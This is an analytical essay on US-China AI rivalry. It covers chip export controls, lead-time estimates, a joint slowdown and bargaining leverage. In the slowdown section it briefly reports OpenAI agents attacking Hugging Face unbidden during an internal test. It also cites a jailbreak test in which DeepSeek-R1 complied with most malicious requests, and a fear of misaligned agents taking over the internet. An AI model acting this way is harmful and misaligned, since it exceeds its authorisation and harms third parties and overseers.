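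In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that a state about to dominate the world through AI would provoke rivals such as China into sabotaging its projects. They argue that rivals would start with cyberattacks and strike data centres if those failed. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also want governments to track AI chips as closely as nuclear material, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

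The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic unless development stops, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that needs both the United States and China. The two countries would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Because they don't trust each other, members would have to track their chips and let others verify how the chips are used.

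The Chinese government has opposed exclusion for years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 rejected "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, has argued that cooperation on AI safety must rise above geopolitics. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the state-run Global Times described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance.

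### Denial

Chinese models have gained dangerous capabilities within months of American ones. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated network attack about three months after an American model first did, though much less reliably. By then, four closed models had also completed it, according to UK AISI / CAISI. Moonshot scheduled the release of K3's weights for eleven days after the model's launch. Governments cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and a user who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

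Running such a model takes few chips. At four bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters occupy 1.4 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 18 H100s. Three ordinary eight-chip servers would leave some room for the model's working data. The American rule on overseas rental begins to apply only at about 750 H100s.

Chinese developers also do less to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on American and Chinese prospects in AI, cites a CAISI test that used a common trick to get round models' safeguards. An updated DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic also notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

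Anthropic thinks that stricter enforcement against smuggling, overseas rental and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In its favourable scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, so even this prominent supporter of tighter controls is describing delay. The compute figure that Anthropic cites doesn't fully support the longer lead, either. With tighter restrictions, it says, the United States would have about 11 times China's AI compute. Under the formula used earlier for a compute shortage, that ratio produces a lag of

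ln 11 / ln 15 ≈ 0.89 years,

or between ten and eleven months without any copying. A lead of 24 months would need something more. Anthropic expects AI-assisted research to provide it, because developers with more chips can run more experiments.

Even perfect enforcement of chip restrictions wouldn't permanently keep China from an AI capability. Suppose China's compute stopped growing, a capability required 16 times as much compute as China had, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. China would reach the capability after ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years. If Chinese factories increased the country's compute by half each year, the wait would be 22 months. For China never to reach it, its compute would have to shrink by two-thirds every year, much faster than chips wear out. The calculation assumes that Chinese developers can use the newest methods. If their methods only halved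 the requirement each year, the wait with frozen compute would be four years.

A delay of that length could still matter a great deal. Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and asks how an advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also count, and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would expect China to respond with sabotage, while Anthropic expects such a lead to deter aggression. No state has had a lead of this kind in AI, so both expectations rest on comparisons with other weapons.

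A two-year delay helps keep weapons from terrorists only if governments are better prepared by the end of it, because the capability will be just as dangerous when it arrives.

### Time for defences

A lead of months has already been useful in one case. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before others had a similar model. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, who were among them, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025.

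At the old pace, that month's work would have taken more than a year and a half. The writer scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its release. If the developers kept up their April pace until then, they would do work that would have taken about 18 years at the 2025 rate. They almost certainly can't keep it up, since they will run out of flaws that the model finds easily. Anthropic also has a reason to advertise its model, and a count of bugs doesn't measure how many an attacker could have used.

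A repair protects only the people who install it. Browsers update themselves, but hospitals and power companies may run old software for years. Publishing a repair can put them at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A lead of seven months is therefore long enough to repair widely used, actively maintained software, but probably too short for much industrial equipment.

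The coalition would also need rules for its own developers. Restricting access to a model gains time only if no other member releases an equally capable one to the public, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed one of UK AISI's multi-step attacks by May. Keeping chips from China doesn't prevent such releases. By the earlier estimates, the chip limits account for between a third and nearly all of a six-month lag, so they may add only two months to the time available.

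A few months would help less in biology. Amodei warns in the same 2026 essay that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, and that biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks. A software company can release a fix within days of finding a flaw, but developing a vaccine, testing it and making enough for a population takes much longer. Some defences, such as better ventilation in public buildings, take years.

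Defenders will need the same head start for each new generation of models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* quotes a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, about AI that could cripple governments and businesses: "The timeline is not years, it is months." On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have lagged the leading models by an average of seven months since 2023 and have never caught up. A coalition that aims to give defenders a head start needs only that pattern to continue, which makes this the most realistic of the four aims.

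### A joint slowdown

After a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target, Amodei (2026) called for the leading developers to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes an "extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Under his plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators, then agree on limits with others in democratic countries. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. But he opposes an American slowdown while Chinese developers are free to carry on, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and wants tighter chip controls to protect the lead.

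How much time could the lead provide? Suppose that the coalition is L months ahead and stops improving its models, while the outsider continues at a fraction p of its earlier pace. The outsider catches up after

L / p months.

The table shows the result for three leads. Seven months is Epoch AI's average. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do. Eighteen months is the middle of the range that Anthropic thinks stricter enforcement could achieve.

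| Lead at the start | Outsider at full pace | At half pace | At a quarter of its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months | 72 months |

If the coalition slows to a fraction q of its former pace instead of stopping, the outsider needs L / (p − q) months, and never catches up if p is no larger than q. The coalition gives up a share 1 − q of its progress during that period, so the extra time it gains before reaching any dangerous level is

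L × (1 − q) / (p − q) months.

If the outsider keeps its full pace, the time a coalition can gain by slowing down before it loses its lead always equals the lead, L. A coalition seven months ahead can stop for seven months or run at half speed for fourteen, and it gains seven months either way. To gain a year by stopping, it would need the outsider to slow to 58% of its former pace, and to gain two years, to 29%.

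The outsider may well slow down, because it learns from the leader's models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely, about six and a half months further behind than they are today. If they lost those six and a half months within a year, they would make five and a half months of progress in that year, so p would be about 0.46. A seven-month lead would then last 15 months.

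But a developer seven months behind wouldn't slow down at once, because it could keep learning from the leader's latest public models after the leader stopped. It would run out of better models to copy only as it neared the frontier. If it kept its full pace until it was two months behind and then fell to 46% of that pace, it would catch up in a little over nine months. It would then move past the frontier slowly, which would give the coalition more time to react than if it overtook suddenly.

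ChinaTalk also considers the case where American companies keep developing models but release them six months later than usual. Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the true American lead might stay the same or grow. The delay would help against misuse by the public but wouldn't reduce the dangers of unreleased models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were part of a test inside OpenAI.

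ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China to regulate its own developers. One of its arguments is that capability rises only slowly with compute. By the earlier formula, a developer that gives up half of its compute falls back by about three months. A modest cut is therefore tolerable, but it delays progress by only those three months, because progress then resumes from the lower level. A lasting slowdown requires limiting how fast compute grows or methods improve.

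These calculations could be wrong, because the coalition has to estimate both L and p, and the outsider can keep its best models secret. If the coalition believes it is seven months ahead but is only four ahead, an outsider at half pace catches up in eight months instead of fourteen. An outsider that stole the coalition's model weights could eliminate the lead at once. Hiding a model's reasoning also gives only limited protection against copying. ChinaTalk points out that when a customer uses a model for programming, many of the model's actions run on the customer's own computer, so a Chinese developer using the model can record them and learn from them. Programming is the skill a model needs most to help build its successor, so an outsider whose models programmed well could speed up just when the coalition expected it to slow down.

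Governments would find such a change hard to detect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Missiles were visible to satellites, so the superpowers could agree to limit them. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys ways for each side to check that the other is slowing down, some of which work without the other's help. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a cruder limit, on how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Inspectors could check this far more easily than the speed of research, but it wouldn't limit progress from better methods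 on existing chips.

Supporters of a slowdown disagree about whether it needs China. *America First* suggests that the United States might act alone because only it can produce a frontier model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. With a seven-month lead, the United States could stop for five years and stay ahead only if China slowed to less than 12% of its former pace. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down. He was responding to a follow-up essay published the day before by Amodei, who calls a pause neither feasible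 nor desirable and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects the choice between racing and reaching an agreement. He argues that the entente is against America's own security interests because nobody knows how to control the AI that it would race to build. In his view, the American and Chinese governments each have a selfish reason to stop their own companies from building it, whatever the other does. His argument depends on both governments believing in the danger, and President Trump, at least, doesn't appear to. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Trump has opposed a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

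A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which The New Indian Express summarises, puts this disagreement into a model of a two-player race. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. In one case, both would like to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the laggard stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. Chips still matter to the coalition here because they affect how long the sprint takes.

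### Bargaining power

Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made nearly the opposite case in 2025, when he lobbied President Trump to permit H20 sales. According to Phenomenal World (2025), he argued that America gains more from a China that depends on American chips than from one that has none. Both strategies treat chips as a source of influence, but Huang would increase China's dependence by selling to it, while Anthropic would use the dependence that already exists.

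The H20 was part of a bargain, though not one about AI. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had included the resumption of H20 sales in a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and whose production China dominates. Each country controlled supplies the other wanted, and it isn't clear which gave way. Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the H20 and later the far better H200. A government that turns down chips it is offered is unlikely to make large concessions to get them, unless the offer includes something much better.

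The two governments have since begun to talk about AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". We can't tell from either name why Beijing agreed. The announcement followed a year in which Washington had mostly loosened its limits on chip sales, and came eight weeks before the strict rule on rental. Nobody has reported that China accepted any limit on its AI in return for chips. China agreed to talk when the lag was well under a year, which suggests that opening a dialogue doesn't require the commanding lead that Anthropic wants, though agreeing on limits might.

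A threat to cut off chips also weakens as the target country builds substitutes. By ChinaTalk's count, China rents 1.0 million of its 2.8 million H100-equivalents overseas. Losing all the rented chips would divide China's compute by about 1.6, a delay of two months by the formula for a compute shortage. If China tripled its stock of domestically made chips and rented the same number as now, the delay would be only one month. Companies that depend heavily on rented chips, such as Moonshot, would be set back much more than these national averages suggest.

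RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion article hostile to Amodei, blames the controls for this substitution, while Anthropic sees little evidence that Chinese factories will challenge the American and allied lead. Figures from 80,000 Hours support Anthropic's view for now. The organisation expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, and says only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory. The threat will therefore keep some force for several years, but using it repeatedly would give China more reason to replace what it still buys.

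The coalition's members would also have to keep cooperating. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that the first American controls drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will, and that both still resist parts of the rules. Washington also depends on Dutch machines and East Asian factories, as Sebastian Mallaby notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, so the coalition's smaller members have power over Washington through the same chokepoints the coalition uses against China.

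Amodei's plan for negotiation has a timing problem. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and work up to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. The Indian Express reports that he thinks widening the lead over the next three to five years would create more room to negotiate limits later. But he also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misaligned agents could be able to take over the internet. If he is right about the danger, the most important agreements are needed before the lead has widened. Narrow agreements might be possible by then, because a ban on help with biological weapons would protect both countries whatever the size of the lead.

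Amodei's language may also make negotiation harder. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, by Falcucci, calls it unrealistic to expect Beijing to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". Falcucci accepts that the arguments for export controls may be sound, but would emphasise what both countries stand to lose. Less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, Beijing did agree to the dialogue, though with the American government and not with Amodei.

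### Would exclusion work better on other states?

China is unusually hard to exclude because it has its own chipmakers, rich technology companies, many of the world's best AI researchers and dozens of capable developers. Gul gives the example of Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods and released its first AI models in 2025. Within a year, those models handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

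A country with none of these advantages would find it much harder to train its own frontier model. If it were limited to a thousandth of the compute needed for a given capability, and better methods cut that requirement threefold each year, it would have to wait ln 1000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years, compared with 2.5 years for China in the earlier example. The wait might be longer, because the country would have fewer people able to apply the methods. Smuggling could shorten it, since the final training run for a model like V4 Pro takes only about 2,000 Blackwell chips. But the country would also need engineers, a suitable data centre and enough chips for experiments.

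Bargaining also works better on a country that can't make chips or easily buy them elsewhere. Malaysia introduced export permits after Washington threatened Malaysia's own chip supply. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Huawei equipment and reduce its ties to China before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Both countries also had other reasons to want good relations with Washington. A state already under heavy sanctions, such as North Korea, has much less to lose from new restrictions.

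A poorer country can still use models that somebody else has trained. Any government or criminal group with a few servers can run a Chinese open-weight model, so it lags in using AI by about as much as China lags in building it. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies it could run, but it might rent more chips from Chinese companies. Anthropic describes a future in which Huawei and Alibaba have data centres throughout the poorer parts of the world.

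The coalition's power to deny AI to others therefore depends partly on China. Anthropic says that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models private. If they did, smaller states and terrorist groups would lose their easiest source, though China would keep the capability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that China has its own reasons to keep such weapons from terrorists. An agreement with China not to publish the most dangerous models could do more against those groups than chip controls, but the coalition would have to negotiate it while excluding China.
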